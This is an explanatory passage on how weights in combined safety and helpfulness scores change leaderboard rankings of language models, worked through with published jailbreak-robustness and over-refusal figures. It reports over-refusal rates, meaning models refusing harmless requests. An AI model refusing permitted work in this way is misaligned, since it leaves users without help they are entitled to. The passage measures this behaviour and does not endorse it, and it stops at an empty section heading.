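# How sensitive model rankings are to the weights in combined safety and helpfulness scores

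## How weights turn several scores into one ranking

A leaderboard for AI models ranks language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, from best to worst. Usually the evaluator has run every model through several tests, and different models do best on different tests. To combine the results into one ranking, the evaluator gives each test a weight, multiplies each model's score by that weight, adds up the products and sorts the models by the total. Someone has to choose the weights because the test results don't determine them, and another evaluator with the same results but different weights may well publish a different ranking. A weight sensitivity test changes the weights to find out which parts of the ranking stay the same.

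Choosing weights is especially difficult for leaderboards that cover both safety and helpfulness. A typical safety test sends a model harmful requests and counts the refusals, or tries jailbreaks, which are prompts written to trick a model into ignoring its rules. A model that refused everything would get full marks but be useless. So evaluators also measure over-refusal, which is how often a model refuses harmless requests, typically ones that look dangerous, like a question about how to kill a computer process.

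In *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff*, Al Hasan and Biswas (2026) measured how often 21 freely downloadable models refused benign prompts and how often they gave unsafe answers to toxic ones. On OR-Bench, a test built around harmless prompts that resemble unsafe ones, DeepSeek-R1-7B refused 0.26% of the benign prompts and gave unsafe answers to 29.71% of the toxic ones. Airavata-7B refused 40.70% of the benign prompts and gave unsafe answers to 11.70% of the toxic ones. Across all 21 models, the two rates had a correlation of −0.03, so a model's refusal rate on benign prompts was of little use in predicting its rate of unsafe answers.

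The two failures look much more closely linked in *SSP-Bench* (2026), a test suite for safety, security and privacy, where safety scores and over-refusal rates have a rank correlation of 0.84. The Qwen 3.5 models there score 98–99% on safety but answer only 78–84% of the harmless borderline questions. Differences in how the studies measure safety probably explain part of the gap. Al Hasan and Biswas count a harmless reply to a toxic prompt as safe, whereas a test that rewards refusals picks up a model's general readiness to refuse, which also raises its over-refusal rate. The disagreement matters less for a ranking than it might seem, because even if safety and helpfulness scores were statistically independent, one model would be safer and the other more helpful in half of all pairs, and the weights would decide which ranks higher.

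Evaluators can report the scores separately, but there are two reasons to combine them. *Libra-Leaderboard* (Li, Han and colleagues, 2024) argues that leaderboards influence what developers work on and that most reward capability alone, so a single number that includes safety gives developers a reason to improve both. The paper combines the scores with a rule that favours balanced models instead of a weighted sum. The second reason is that a buyer who can deploy only one model has to combine the scores somehow, and a published formula is easier to check than a private judgement.

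Combining several scores into one loses information. In *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"*, Stewart, Botter and colleagues (2026) audited HELM Safety, a leaderboard that reports one normalized mean of five benchmarks. They pointed out that two models with the same total can differ sharply on any particular behaviour. A composite can still rank models overall, but it cannot show that the higher-ranked model is safer in the respect a given buyer cares about.

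### The weighted sum

Call each thing on which every model gets a score a criterion. If there are $n$ criteria, a model's score on criterion $j$ is $x_j$ and the weight of that criterion is $w_j$, then the combined score is

$$S = w_1x_1 + w_2x_2 + \dots + w_nx_n = \sum_{j=1}^{n} w_j x_j .$$

No weight is negative and the weights sum to 1, so each weight is a share of the total. Every criterion must be scored so that higher is better.

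A plain average is also a weighted sum, with every weight equal to $1/n$, so an evaluator who publishes an average has chosen weights. *SLIM* (2026), a paper on merging language models, averages two criteria in its balanced safety score, $(R_h + 100 - R_b)/2$, where $R_h$ is the percentage of harmful prompts the model refuses and $R_b$ is the percentage of benign prompts it refuses. Subtracting $R_b$ from 100 turns a failure rate into a success rate, and dividing by two gives each criterion half the weight. The paper's merged Llama model refused 75.6% of harmful prompts and 16.3% of benign ones, for a score of 79.6.

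Leaving a criterion out is the same as giving it a weight of zero. The main ranking in *SLIM* averages scores from five domains, one of which is safety, measured only on harmful prompts. Without safety, each of the other four domains makes up a quarter of the average instead of a fifth, and the paper's own method falls from first to third of 11 on Llama.

The score for a single dataset can also contain implicit weights, set by how many items cover each topic. HarmBench, one of the datasets in HELM Safety, averages its items into one score, and 100 of the 398 items that Stewart and colleagues analysed are requests for copyrighted text. Copyright therefore accounts for about a quarter of the HarmBench score.

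A criterion with a large weight can still have little effect on the ranking. If all models score the same on it, it adds the same amount to every total and leaves the order unchanged at any weight below 100%. In three of the HELM Safety datasets that Stewart and colleagues examined, nearly every model passes nearly every item, with mean pass rates of 0.92 to 0.94. HarmBench, with a mean pass rate of 0.67, leaves much more room for models to differ.

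The weight space is the set of all possible weight vectors. With two criteria, it is a line segment, because one weight determines the other. With three, it is a triangle, and each corner puts all the weight on a single criterion. With nine, it has eight dimensions, which is too many to draw, so larger problems need sampling.

### Weights as exchange rates

The ratio of two weights sets how many points on one criterion make up for one point on the other. This is more exact than reading a weight as a measure of importance, as people tend to do when they say "safety matters twice as much". Suppose a model gains one point on criterion 1 and loses $d$ points on criterion 2. Its combined score changes by $w_1 - w_2d$, which is zero when $d = w_1/w_2$. With weights of 0.75 on safety and 0.25 on helpfulness, a gain of one point in safety offsets a loss of three points in helpfulness. On a chart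 with one score on each axis, models with equal combined scores lie on a straight line, and changing the ratio of the weights changes its slope.

Weights act as exchange rates between scores, so they make sense only when the units are known. The leaderboard in *Dynaboard* (Ma, Ethayarajh and colleagues, 2021) combined accuracy with speed in examples per second and memory in gigabytes. It used a method from microeconomics to estimate the rates at which users would trade qualities like speed and memory for performance. By default, performance received half the weight, and the other half was split among speed, memory, fairness and robustness. Users could change the weights and see how the ranking changed, because Ma and colleagues believed there is "no single correct way to rank models".

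The units problem remains when all the scores are percentages, though it is easier to overlook. Equal weights on jailbreak robustness and over-refusal mean that one more jailbreak withstood per hundred counts exactly as much as one more harmless request answered per hundred. An evaluator may believe that, but few who publish an average have considered whether they do.

### Dominance

One model dominates another if it is at least as good on every criterion and better on at least one. No choice of non-negative weights can rank the dominating model below the other, because its lead in combined score is the sum of $w_j$ times its lead on criterion $j$, and none of these terms is negative.

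In the OR-Bench figures that Al Hasan and Biswas report, Qwen-2.5-7B refused 0.80% of benign prompts and gave unsafe output on 0.16% of toxic ones. Llama-3-8B did worse on both measures, at 11.12% and 0.30%, so Qwen dominates it and ranks ahead whether the weights favor safety or helpfulness. Qwen does not dominate DeepSeek-R1-7B, which refused 0.26% of benign prompts but gave unsafe output on 29.71% of toxic ones. An evaluator would still have to weight over-refusal very heavily to prefer DeepSeek.

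If neither model dominates the other, each is ahead for some weights, because all the weight can be put on a criterion where that model is better. With a weighted sum, two models with different scores therefore either keep the same order for all weights or can be ranked either way depending on the weights.

### Six models on two criteria

In *aiXamine*, Deniz, Boshmaf and colleagues (2026) published scores for 121 models on nine criteria, which they call services. Their default ranking weights the nine equally, and they also tried other weights. To keep the arithmetic short, the example below uses only six of the models and two of the criteria, jailbreak robustness and over-refusal. Deniz and colleagues do not publish a ranking based on these two criteria alone.

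A higher over-refusal score means, despite the name, that the model refuses fewer harmless requests. Several model labels also refer to smaller or faster versions than they suggest: "GPT-5" is GPT-5 mini, "Gemini 3" is the preview of Gemini 3 Flash, "Claude-4.5" is Claude Haiku 4.5 and "Grok 4" is Grok 4 Fast. Deniz and colleagues last tested these four and GPT-4o in November and December 2025. They give no date for Qwen3.5-27B, which they ran on their own machines. Newer models have since overtaken all six, so these results are not advice on which model to buy.

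Let $w$ be the safety weight, which applies to jailbreak robustness, and $1-w$ the weight on over-refusal. GPT-5's combined score is $90.2w + 87.9(1-w)$, which simplifies to $87.9 + 2.3w$. Every model's combined score is a straight line in $w$, from its over-refusal score at $w = 0$ to its jailbreak score at $w = 1$.

| Model | Jailbreak robustness | Over-refusal | Combined score | At $w = 0.5$ |
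|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 90.2 | 87.9 | $87.9 + 2.3w$ | 89.05 |
| Gemini 3 | 70.3 | 94.4 | $94.4 - 24.1w$ | 82.35 |
| Claude-4.5 | 98.5 | 82.3 | $82.3 + 16.2w$ | 90.40 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 99.5 | 79.6 | $79.6 + 19.9w$ | 89.55 |
| Grok 4 | 73.2 | 88.3 | $88.3 - 15.1w$ | 80.75 |
| GPT-4o | 51.4 | 94.4 | $94.4 - 43.0w$ | 72.90 |

At equal weights Claude-4.5 leads with 90.4, ahead of Qwen3.5-27B with 89.55 and GPT-5 with 89.05. To see how far that lead depends on the weights, find where the lines cross. Gemini 3 and GPT-5 tie when $94.4 - 24.1w = 87.9 + 2.3w$, so $6.5 = 26.4w$ and $w = 0.246$. This is the tie weight of the pair: below it Gemini 3 is ahead, above it GPT-5. The same calculation for the other pairs gives:

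| | GPT-5 | Claude-4.5 | Qwen3.5-27B | Grok 4 | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Gemini 3** | 0.246 | 0.300 | 0.336 | 0.678 | none |
| **GPT-5** | | 0.403 | 0.472 | 0.023 | 0.143 |
| **Claude-4.5** | | | 0.730 | 0.192 | 0.204 |
| **Qwen3.5-27B** | | | | 0.249 | 0.235 |
| **Grok 4** | | | | | 0.219 |

The top-ranked model changes three times as the safety weight $w$ increases. Gemini 3 leads when $w$ is below 0.246, GPT-5 from 0.246 to 0.403, Claude-4.5 from 0.403 to 0.730, and Qwen3.5-27B above that. Four of the six models can therefore truthfully be called the best at combining safety with helpfulness, depending on the choice of $w$.

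The changeovers are easier to judge as exchange rates between the two scores. Claude-4.5 scores 8.3 points higher than GPT-5 on jailbreak robustness and 5.6 points lower on over-refusal, so it ranks higher for anyone who values a jailbreak point at more than about 0.67 of an over-refusal point. Qwen3.5-27B scores one point higher than Claude-4.5 on jailbreak robustness and 2.7 points lower on over-refusal, so it ranks above Claude-4.5 only for someone who values a jailbreak point at more than about 2.7 over-refusal points. In general, if one model leads by $a$ points on jailbreak robustness and the other leads by $b$ points on over-refusal, they tie when the weight on jailbreak robustness is $b/(a+b)$.

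Of the 15 pairs, 14 have a tie weight between 0 and 1 and can therefore reverse, which is an unusually high share. The exception is Gemini 3 and GPT-4o. Gemini 3 scores far higher on jailbreak robustness and slightly higher on over-refusal, where the scores of 94.43 and 94.39 appear tied only because of rounding. Across all the models in *aiXamine*, the correlation between jailbreak robustness and over-refusal is only −0.39, so a longer list would contain more pairs with a fixed order.

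No model dominates Grok 4, yet it never ranks first under any weights. Its best rank is third, which requires a safety weight below 0.023. The average of GPT-5's and Gemini 3's scores, 80.25 on jailbreak robustness and 91.15 on over-refusal, beats Grok 4 on both criteria. Under any weights, at least one of those two models scores as well as their average, so at least one ranks above Grok 4. Being undominated is therefore necessary for a model to rank first outright under some weights, but it is not sufficient.

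### Comparing two orders with Kendall's tau

Who comes first is only part of a ranking. To measure how far two whole orders agree, take every pair of models and check whether both orders put the same one ahead. If $C$ pairs agree and $D$ pairs disagree, and there are no ties, Kendall's tau is

$$\tau = \frac{C - D}{n(n-1)/2},$$

where $n$ is now the number of models and the denominator is the number of pairs. Identical orders give 1 and exactly reversed orders give −1.

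At $w = 0.5$, the six models rank in the order Claude-4.5, Qwen3.5-27B, GPT-5, Gemini 3, Grok 4, GPT-4o. At $w = 0.8$, the order is Qwen3.5-27B, Claude-4.5, GPT-5, Grok 4, Gemini 3, GPT-4o. Two of the 15 pairs have swapped, so tau is $(13 - 2)/15 = 0.73$. Moving the weight the same distance in the other direction, to $w = 0.2$, gives the order Gemini 3, GPT-5, GPT-4o, Claude-4.5, Grok 4, Qwen3.5-27B. Nine pairs have swapped from the order at $w = 0.5$, so tau is $(6 - 9)/15 = -0.2$, which is negative because the two orders disagree on more pairs than they agree on.

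With two criteria, each model's combined score is a straight line in $w$, and two different lines cross at most once. The number of pairs that swap order between two values of $w$ is therefore the number of tie weights between them. Twelve of the 14 tie weights in the table are below 0.5 because the six models differ much more on jailbreak robustness, where scores run from 51.4 to 99.5, than on over-refusal, where they run from 79.6 to 94.4. When the jailbreak gap $a$ between two models is larger than their over-refusal gap $b$, the tie weight $b/(a+b)$ is below one half. At equal weights, jailbreak robustness already determines most of the order, so raising its weight changes the ranking little, while lowering it changes the ranking a lot.

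Tau counts every pair equally. Two pairs swap places between $w = 0.5$ and $w = 0.8$. One swap replaces the leader and the other exchanges fourth and fifth place, but each lowers tau by 0.13.

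## Deciding which weights to test

In the six-model example, lowering the jailbreak weight from 0.5 to 0.2 reversed nine of the 15 pairs. This matters only if 0.2 is a reasonable weight. A weight test therefore starts with a plausible set, the weights that the evaluator or the users accept as reasonable. The set can be the whole weight space or just a few points. A smaller set usually leaves fewer pairs whose order depends on the weights, but it requires the evaluator to defend more judgements.

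The table applies five plausible sets of weights to the six models, where $w$ is again the weight on jailbreak robustness. The last two rows use invented figures, explained below.

| Plausible set | Values of $w$ | Possible leaders | Pairs that can reverse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole weight space | 0 to 1 | Gemini 3, GPT-5, Claude-4.5, Qwen3.5-27B | 14 |
| Safety counts at least as much as helpfulness | 0.5 to 1 | Claude-4.5, Qwen3.5-27B | 2 |
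| Range around equal weights | 0.4 to 0.6 | GPT-5, Claude-4.5 | 2 |
| Two user profiles | 0.09 and 0.50 | Gemini 3, Claude-4.5 | 11 |
| Weights inferred from two choices | 0.5 to 0.67 | Claude-4.5 | 0 |

With more than two criteria, the plausible weights usually form a region instead of an interval, but comparing two models across that region is still easy. One model's lead over another is a weighted sum of its leads on the criteria, so a model that is ahead under two weight vectors is also ahead under every mixture of the two. If the region has flat sides, the evaluator only needs to compare the models at its corners, because a model that is ahead at every corner is ahead throughout the region.

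### The whole space, an order or a range

Testing every possible weight takes the least judgement, and nobody can accuse the evaluator of leaving out inconvenient weights. But two models keep the same order at every weight only if one dominates the other, so most interesting comparisons will fail this test. The test also includes weights that hardly anyone would defend. At $w = 0$, the ranking depends only on over-refusal, so a model that answered every request, even harmful ones, would come first.

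Many people who couldn't put a number on the safety weight would still agree that safety matters at least as much as helpfulness. In the example, adding that restriction reduces the number of model pairs whose order can reverse from 14 to two. An evaluator with more than two criteria can rank them by importance. The corners of the resulting region of allowed weights give all the weight to the first criterion, or split it equally between the first two, the first three and so on. One model therefore stays ahead of another if it has the higher average on each of these groups of criteria.

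The statement becomes ambiguous when there are several safety criteria. Suppose there are eight, plus one for over-refusal. If the eight together must weigh at least as much as over-refusal, almost no weight vectors are excluded. If each of the eight must weigh at least as much as over-refusal, only one in nine random weight vectors qualifies. Ranking all nine criteria by importance is a stronger assumption still. Across all weight vectors consistent with such a ranking, the average weight is 0.31 for the first criterion and 0.012 for the last.

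Testing a range around the published weights shows only whether the ranking would hold if the evaluator had chosen slightly different weights. The result can depend on how wide the range is. Claude-4.5 leads everywhere between 0.41 and 0.59, but GPT-5 leads at the lower end of a range from 0.40 to 0.60, and it would be hard to argue for one range over the other. This approach also assumes that the published weights are roughly right, but equal weights are often just a default. If nine criteria are weighted equally and each weight can rise or fall by half, over-refusal gets at most 0.17, so the test leaves out anyone who would give it 0.25.

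Both kinds of restriction are easy to apply to random draws. *Multiple criteria hierarchy process for sorting problems under uncertainty* (2019) explains that the evaluator can sort each drawn set of weights into the required order, or discard the draws that fall outside the ranges. Sorting matters when there are many criteria, because only one random draw in 362,880 would put nine criteria in the right order.

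### User profiles

A profile is a complete weight vector for one kind of user. Deniz and colleagues wrote six, including one for healthcare and one for coding assistants. A buyer can find the profile closest to their own situation and read off a ranking. By the corner rule, a model that beats another under every profile also beats it under any mixture of the profiles.

The weakness is that a description doesn't determine the weights. Two evaluators could agree that a hospital should emphasise accuracy, privacy and safety and still weight them quite differently. Deniz and colleagues call their own weights "one reasonable instantiation". A short list of profiles can also miss some kinds of users.

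One way to tie a profile to facts is to work out the weight from how often each failure would occur and how much it would cost. Suppose a share $p$ of requests are jailbreak attempts, and one successful jailbreak is as bad as $c$ wrongly refused requests. Then the weight on jailbreak robustness should be

$$w = \frac{pc}{pc + (1-p)}.$$

If $c$ is 100 and one request in 100 is a jailbreak attempt, then $w$ is 0.50 and Claude-4.5 comes first. If only one request in 1,000 is a jailbreak attempt, $w$ falls to 0.09 and Gemini 3 comes first, even though the two users agree about how bad each failure is. The calculation assumes that models fail as often in real use as in the tests, which is doubtful because test designers pick difficult prompts.

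### Asking people for weights

The remaining option is to get the weights from the people affected by the result. *The Financing of Innovative SMEs* (2013), a paper on credit ratings, uses a card method named after Simos. A person arranges cards, one for each criterion, from least to most important, adds blank cards where the gap is larger, and says how many times as important the top criterion is as the bottom one. The weights then rise by the same amount from each card to the next, counting the blanks.

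Suppose someone puts over-refusal at the bottom, privacy next, then two blank cards, and jailbreak robustness at the top, and calls the top criterion five times as important as the bottom one. The top is four steps above the bottom, so each step adds 1 and the raw weights are 1, 2 and 5. Dividing by their sum gives 0.125, 0.25 and 0.625. With a ratio of three instead of five, jailbreak robustness would get 0.55. The method turns rough answers into exact-looking weights. It also relies on people's judgments of importance in general, rather than how many points on one criterion they would trade for a point on another.

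The weights people give depend on how the evaluator divides up the criteria. *Notes on the Weighting Biases in Value Trees* (Pöyhönen and Hämäläinen, 1998) re-examined earlier experiments which suggested that a criterion gets more weight if it appears as several separate parts. *Quantifying and Mitigating the Splitting Bias and Other Value Tree-Induced Weighting Biases* proposes that people start from weights suggested by how the list is divided and adjust them too little, so their weights end up too close together. The paper's data, from employees of an electric utility, fitted this explanation.

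Pöyhönen and Hämäläinen objected to drawing conclusions about individuals from group averages, which tend towards equal weights. Their objection is a good reason for a weight test to keep each person's weights instead of averaging them. The individual weights show how far people disagree, and the plausible set should cover that disagreement.

What people say is important may also differ from what they like in practice. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (2026) surveyed 1,500 people and compared the importance they gave to attributes such as safety and helpfulness with the AI responses they rewarded. When the study used text features to represent the attributes, the estimated link between the stated importance of safety and the responses people rewarded was 0.19 to 0.27, with standard errors of 0.16 to 0.18, so there may have been no link. Other ways of representing the attributes gave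 estimates as high as 0.88, with a standard error of 0.27. How well stated importance predicts what people reward may therefore depend on how the researcher measures safety.

### Inferring weights from choices

An evaluator can have people choose between responses instead of asking them how important safety and helpfulness are. OpenAI did something close to this to evaluate safe-completion training, which rewards a model for being as helpful as possible within safety limits rather than teaching it when to refuse. In *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025) took 2,000 ChatGPT prompts on illicit topics and showed reviewers two models' responses to each. Three to five reviewers per pair rated the safety of both responses from 0 to 3, said which was more helpful, and then said which better balanced helping and avoiding harm.

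A balance choice limits the possible weights when one response is safer and the other is more helpful. If the safer response leads by $a$ points on safety and trails by $b$ points on helpfulness, the tie weight is $b/(a+b)$, as it is for two models. A reviewer who picks the safer response must have a safety weight of at least $b/(a+b)$, and one who picks the more helpful response must have a safety weight of at most $b/(a+b)$.

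For example, a reviewer who gives up 33 points of safety for 67 points of helpfulness has a safety weight of at most 0.67. If the reviewer also prefers a response that is 50 points safer to one that is 50 points more helpful, the weight is at least 0.5. These two choices determine the full ranking of the six models if a point means the same on the response scales as on the leaderboard. That assumption needs checking, because the safety of one answer is not the same quantity as the share of jailbreaks a model withstands.

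The totals that Yuan and colleagues published can't be used to set such limits on the weights. Reviewers rated 90% of responses from GPT-5 Thinking, which had safe-completion training, as safe, against 85% for the older o3. They found GPT-5 Thinking more helpful in 56% of comparisons and o3 more helpful in 32%. They also preferred GPT-5 Thinking on balance, but since it leads on both measures, that preference doesn't narrow down the weights. Only individual comparisons in which one response was safer and the other more helpful could do that. Even then, the reviewers recorded which response was more helpful but not by how much, so an analyst would have to get the size of the gap from another source.

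Pooling choices from many people creates another problem. *Implicit Safety Alignment from Crowd Preferences* (2026) restates a theorem that one preference model trained on people who want different things will, with enough data, rank options by their Borda count. An option's Borda count is the average share of people who prefer it to each of the others.

If 45% of a crowd have a safety weight of 0.1 and the other 55% have a weight of 0.9, the first group ranks Gemini 3 first and the second ranks Qwen3.5-27B first. GPT-5 is third in both groups but has the highest Borda count. No single weight can produce the full Borda order, because that order places Gemini 3 above Qwen3.5-27B, which requires a weight below 0.336, and Qwen3.5-27B above Claude-4.5, which requires a weight above 0.730. Estimating weights for each person, or at least for each group, avoids this problem.

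### Weights that depend on the request

People may also want different weights for different requests. Someone can reasonably care only about helpfulness when asking for a recipe and only about safety when somebody else asks for help with a bomb. Wen, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Pragma-VL*, built this into a training method for models that handle both images and text. For each request, GPT-4o chose one of five pairs of weights, with helpfulness first and harmlessness second:

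| Weights | When to use them |
|---|---|
| (1.0, 0.0) | The request is completely harmless |
| (0.7, 0.3) | The request is mostly harmless |
| (0.5, 0.5) | The request is in a grey area, and the available answers force a trade-off |
| (0.3, 0.7) | The request carries a clear but not extreme risk |
| (0.0, 1.0) | The request is for something plainly dangerous, illegal or severely unethical |

GPT-4o repeated the labelling five times, and a formula adjusted the weights, generally moving weight towards whichever score, helpfulness or harmlessness, varied less across the five rounds. The final weight on harmlessness averaged 0.73 for requests about sexual crimes but only 0.38 for those about discriminatory depictions. Wen and colleagues wanted robust training labels, but a leaderboard shouldn't copy this step because it mixes up how much a criterion matters with how consistently a judge can score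 it.

A leaderboard needs separate scores for each type of request if its weights depend on the request. Suppose two types are equally common and have safety weights of 0.72 and 0.38. One model scores 95 for safety on the first type and 65 on the second, another scores the reverse, and the two are equally helpful on both types. Both models average 80 for safety, but the first model's combined score is 5.1 points higher because it is safer on the type where safety has more weight. In effect, safety and helpfulness on each type of request are separate criteria, each with a single weight that the evaluator can vary like any other.

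Jailbreak robustness and over-refusal already divide requests into two rough groups, which match the two ends of the *Pragma-VL* scheme but leave out the grey area between them.

### Why a uniform distribution is not neutral

An evaluator who draws weights at random has to decide how likely each part of the plausible set is. The usual default is a Dirichlet distribution with all parameters equal to 1, which is uniform over the weight space. The average total weight it gives to safety and to helpfulness depends on how many criteria each has, so a uniform distribution can still favor one over the other.

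One way to draw $n$ weights uniformly is to cut a stick of length 1 at $n-1$ random points and use the lengths of the pieces. The total length of the first $k$ pieces is the position of the $k$-th cut from the left, which follows a Beta$(k, n-k)$ distribution. The pieces are interchangeable, so the total length of any $k$ of them has the same distribution. If $k$ of the $n$ criteria concern safety, their total weight therefore follows Beta$(k, n-k)$ and averages $k/n$.

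Over-refusal is the only one of the nine criteria in the aiXamine data that measures willingness to answer harmless requests. Its weight exceeds a value $t$ only if all eight points land beyond $t$, which has probability $(1-t)^8$. It is therefore above 0.25 in 10% of draws ($0.75^8$) and above 0.5 in 0.4%. The test is meant to cover every opinion, but its draws rarely give over-refusal as much weight as the other eight criteria combined.

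Splitting a criterion in two can change which model comes first most often, even if the models' scores stay the same. With one criterion for jailbreak robustness and one for over-refusal, Claude-4.5 comes first in 33% of uniform weight draws and Qwen3.5-27B in 27%. If the evaluator splits the jailbreak test into two and every model gets its old jailbreak score on both halves, the total jailbreak weight follows Beta$(2, 1)$ and averages two thirds. Qwen3.5-27B then comes first in 47% of draws and Claude-4.5 in 37%.

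Changing the Dirichlet parameters together doesn't help, because over-refusal still gets an average weight of one ninth. *Insights into Weighted Sum Sampling Approaches for Multi-Criteria Decision Making Problems* (2024) describes how values above 1 push the draws towards the centre of the weight space, where all weights are equal, and values below 1 push them towards its edges and corners.

Drawing the weights between groups first and then within them fixes this. If the groups are over-refusal and the other eight criteria, the first draw picks over-refusal's weight uniformly between 0 and 1, and a second uniform draw divides the remainder among the other eight. Over-refusal's weight then exceeds 0.5 in half of the draws, compared with 0.4% when all nine weights are drawn together. Splitting the jailbreak criterion would change only how the remainder is divided.

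However, a test of safety against helpfulness needs groups that separate the two. Deniz and colleagues sort their criteria into three families and place over-refusal in the same family as hallucination, code security and safety alignment. If an evaluator drew weights for those families and then within them, over-refusal would average one twelfth of the total weight and exceed 0.25 in only 7% of draws, fewer than without any grouping.

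### Every plausible set is somebody's choice

These methods still leave the evaluator with arbitrary choices. Instead of choosing the weights, the evaluator now chooses the plausible set, the groups and the distribution, and could pick them to make a favoured ranking look stable. This objection is correct, and no procedure fully removes the problem, but there are two useful replies.

Evaluators can publish results for several sets of weights, so that readers who reject one set can use another. *Stochastic Multi-criteria Acceptability Analysis (SMAA)*, from the European medicines project IMI PROTECT, did this for weight-loss treatments. SMAA draws many weight vectors and records the rank each option gets. The project ran it with four kinds of weights. The drug sibutramine came first in 74% of simulations with no information about the weights, 82% with either ranges or an order of importance,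 and 83% with elicited weights. The last figure is below 100% because the simulations also varied the clinical data.

The four sets of assumptions did not agree with each other. Gastrointestinal disorders came last in the order of importance and had a range of 0 to 0.4, but their elicited weight was 0.6, the second highest of the five. This disagreement hardly affected first place, since sibutramine led by similar margins in the last three runs. Readers could not have known this if IMI PROTECT had published only one run.

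The other reply is to infer the distribution from comparisons that users make. Arcidiacono, Corrente and Greco (2023), in *Inducing a probability distribution in Stochastic Multicriteria Acceptability Analysis*, start with statements such as "I prefer option A to option B", each of which rules out some weights. Their most accurate method averages the weight vectors that fit the statements, then gives each vector in a sample a probability that decreases with its distance from that average. It uses the rate of decrease that gives the most total probability to the vectors that fit the statements. If no weights fit every statement, the user can withdraw the statements they are least sure of.

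In 1,000 simulations with eight options and four criteria, the method learned from four comparisons and then correctly predicted 85% of the simulated user's other preferences, compared with 68% for uniform weights. With 12 options and six criteria, the gap narrowed to 79% versus 71%, because four answers give less information about a larger problem. Real people would probably be harder to predict, since the simulated users followed a weighted sum exactly and never contradicted themselves. Arcidiacono and colleagues picked the pairs on which uniform weights were most evenly divided, and an evaluator with time for only a few questions could do the same. The evaluator still has to decide whom to ask, and a leaderboard with many kinds of users needs a separate distribution for each group.

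## Changing one weight at a time

The simplest weight test raises or lowers the weight of one criterion and checks whether the order of the models changes. With two criteria, this test covers every possible weighting. With nine, an evaluator who raises one weight must choose which others to lower. Lowering all the others in proportion keeps the ratios among them the same, so any change in the ranking comes from how much the chosen criterion counts relative to the rest.

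The procedure has four steps:

1. Choose a criterion $j$ and a new weight $t$ for it.
2. Multiply every other weight by $(1-t)/(1-w_j)$, so that the weights still sum to 1.
3. Recompute the combined scores and sort the models.
4. Repeat for other values of $t$, then for the other criteria.

If nine criteria start with equal weights of 0.111 and one rises to 0.3, the other eight share the remaining 0.7, or 0.0875 each. Raising only one weight and then dividing all nine by their new total produces the same kind of change, because the division shrinks the other eight in proportion.

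### The tie weight with many criteria

Trying one value of $t$ after another is unnecessary, because a formula gives the exact weight at which two models swap. Let $R_i$ be model $i$'s average over all the other criteria, at their original proportions:

$$R_i = \frac{\sum_{l \neq j} w_l x_{il}}{1 - w_j}.$$

Here $x_{il}$ is model $i$'s score on criterion $l$. Step 2 shrinks or stretches the other weights together, so $R_i$ stays the same whatever $t$ is. The combined score is therefore

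$$S_i(t) = t\,x_{ij} + (1-t)R_i,$$

again a straight line, now in $t$. Setting $S_i(t) = S_k(t)$ for two models $i$ and $k$ gives $t(x_{ij} - x_{kj}) = (1-t)(R_k - R_i)$, and solving for $t$ gives the tie weight:

$$t^* = \frac{R_k - R_i}{(x_{ij} - x_{kj}) + (R_k - R_i)}.$$

If model $i$ has the higher score on criterion $j$ and model $k$ has the higher average on the other criteria, then $t^*$ lies between 0 and 1, and model $i$ passes model $k$ when the weight on criterion $j$ rises above $t^*$. If the same model has both the higher score and the higher average, no weight on criterion $j$ below 1 can reverse their order. With only two criteria, $R$ is the score on the other criterion, and the formula reduces to $b/(a+b)$.

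GPT-5 and Gemini 3 make a good example because they come first and second in the default ranking that Deniz and colleagues publish, with 81.8 and 80.6 points. GPT-5 scores 90.2 on jailbreak robustness and averages 80.8 on the other eight criteria. Gemini 3 scores 70.3 and averages 81.9. The tie weight is

$$t^* = \frac{81.9 - 80.8}{(90.2 - 70.3) + (81.9 - 80.8)} = \frac{1.1}{21.0} = 0.052,$$

so GPT-5 ranks above Gemini 3 whenever jailbreak robustness gets more than 5.2% of the total weight.

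Finding which model leads overall requires the current leader's tie weight with every other model. The nearest tie on each side of the current weight marks the first change of leader in that direction. Beyond that tie, the other models have to be compared with the new leader. As the privacy weight rises, for instance, GPT-4o passes GPT-5 at 0.245 and stays ahead of Claude-4.5 from there on, so Claude-4.5 does not take the lead when it passes GPT-5 at 0.258.

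### Nine criteria, starting from equal weights

The table does this for all nine criteria and the 20 highest-scoring models. Each row changes one weight from 0.111 and rescales the other eight. Adversarial robustness covers language tasks with wording altered to mislead the model, and out-of-distribution robustness covers text with typos and text in unusual styles, such as Shakespearean English. Gemma4-31B and GPT-120B are downloadable models from Google and OpenAI.

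| Criterion | GPT-5 leads at weights | Who takes over | Smallest change needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreak robustness | 0.052 to 0.273 | Gemini 3 below, Claude-4.5 above | −0.059 (−53%) |
| Fairness and bias | 0 to 0.231 | Gemini 3 | +0.120 (+108%) |
| Privacy | 0 to 0.245 | GPT-4o | +0.134 (+120%) |
| Over-refusal | 0 to 0.253 | Gemini 3 | +0.142 (+128%) |
| Adversarial robustness | 0 to 0.272 | Gemini 3 | +0.160 (+144%) |
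| Out-of-distribution robustness | 0 to 0.440 | Gemini 3 | +0.329 (+296%) |
| Safety alignment | 0 to 0.558 | Gemma4-31B | +0.447 (+402%) |
| Code security | 0 to 0.901 | GPT-120B | +0.790 (+711%) |
| Hallucination | 0 to 1 | nobody | none |

The third decimals could shift slightly, since the published scores have only one decimal place.

Lowering the weight on jailbreak robustness far enough would move GPT-5 out of first place, but lowering any other single weight, even to zero, would not. Removing the jailbreak test would turn GPT-5's 1.2-point lead over Gemini 3 into a 1.1-point deficit. GPT-5 stays first at every hallucination weight because it has the best hallucination score and the best average on the other eight criteria.

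The over-refusal row matters most for a dispute about safety and helpfulness. GPT-5 leads until over-refusal gets about a quarter of the total weight. At a weight of 0.5, where over-refusal counts as much as the other eight criteria combined, Gemini 3 ranks first, GPT-4o ranks second, and GPT-5 is about two points behind Gemini 3.

Raising the jailbreak weight beyond GPT-5's range changes the leader twice more. Claude-4.5 leads from 0.273 to 0.809, and Qwen3.5-27B leads above that. The same four models lead in the same order as in the example with only jailbreak robustness and over-refusal, but the lead changes at different weights because jailbreak robustness is now weighed against an average of eight criteria instead of over-refusal alone.

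First place can be fairly secure even when lower places are not. Third-place Gemma4-31B and fourth-place Claude-4.5 are only 0.02 points apart. Raising the jailbreak weight from 0.1111 to 0.1119 would swap them, and a difference that small could come from rounding.

### The critical criterion

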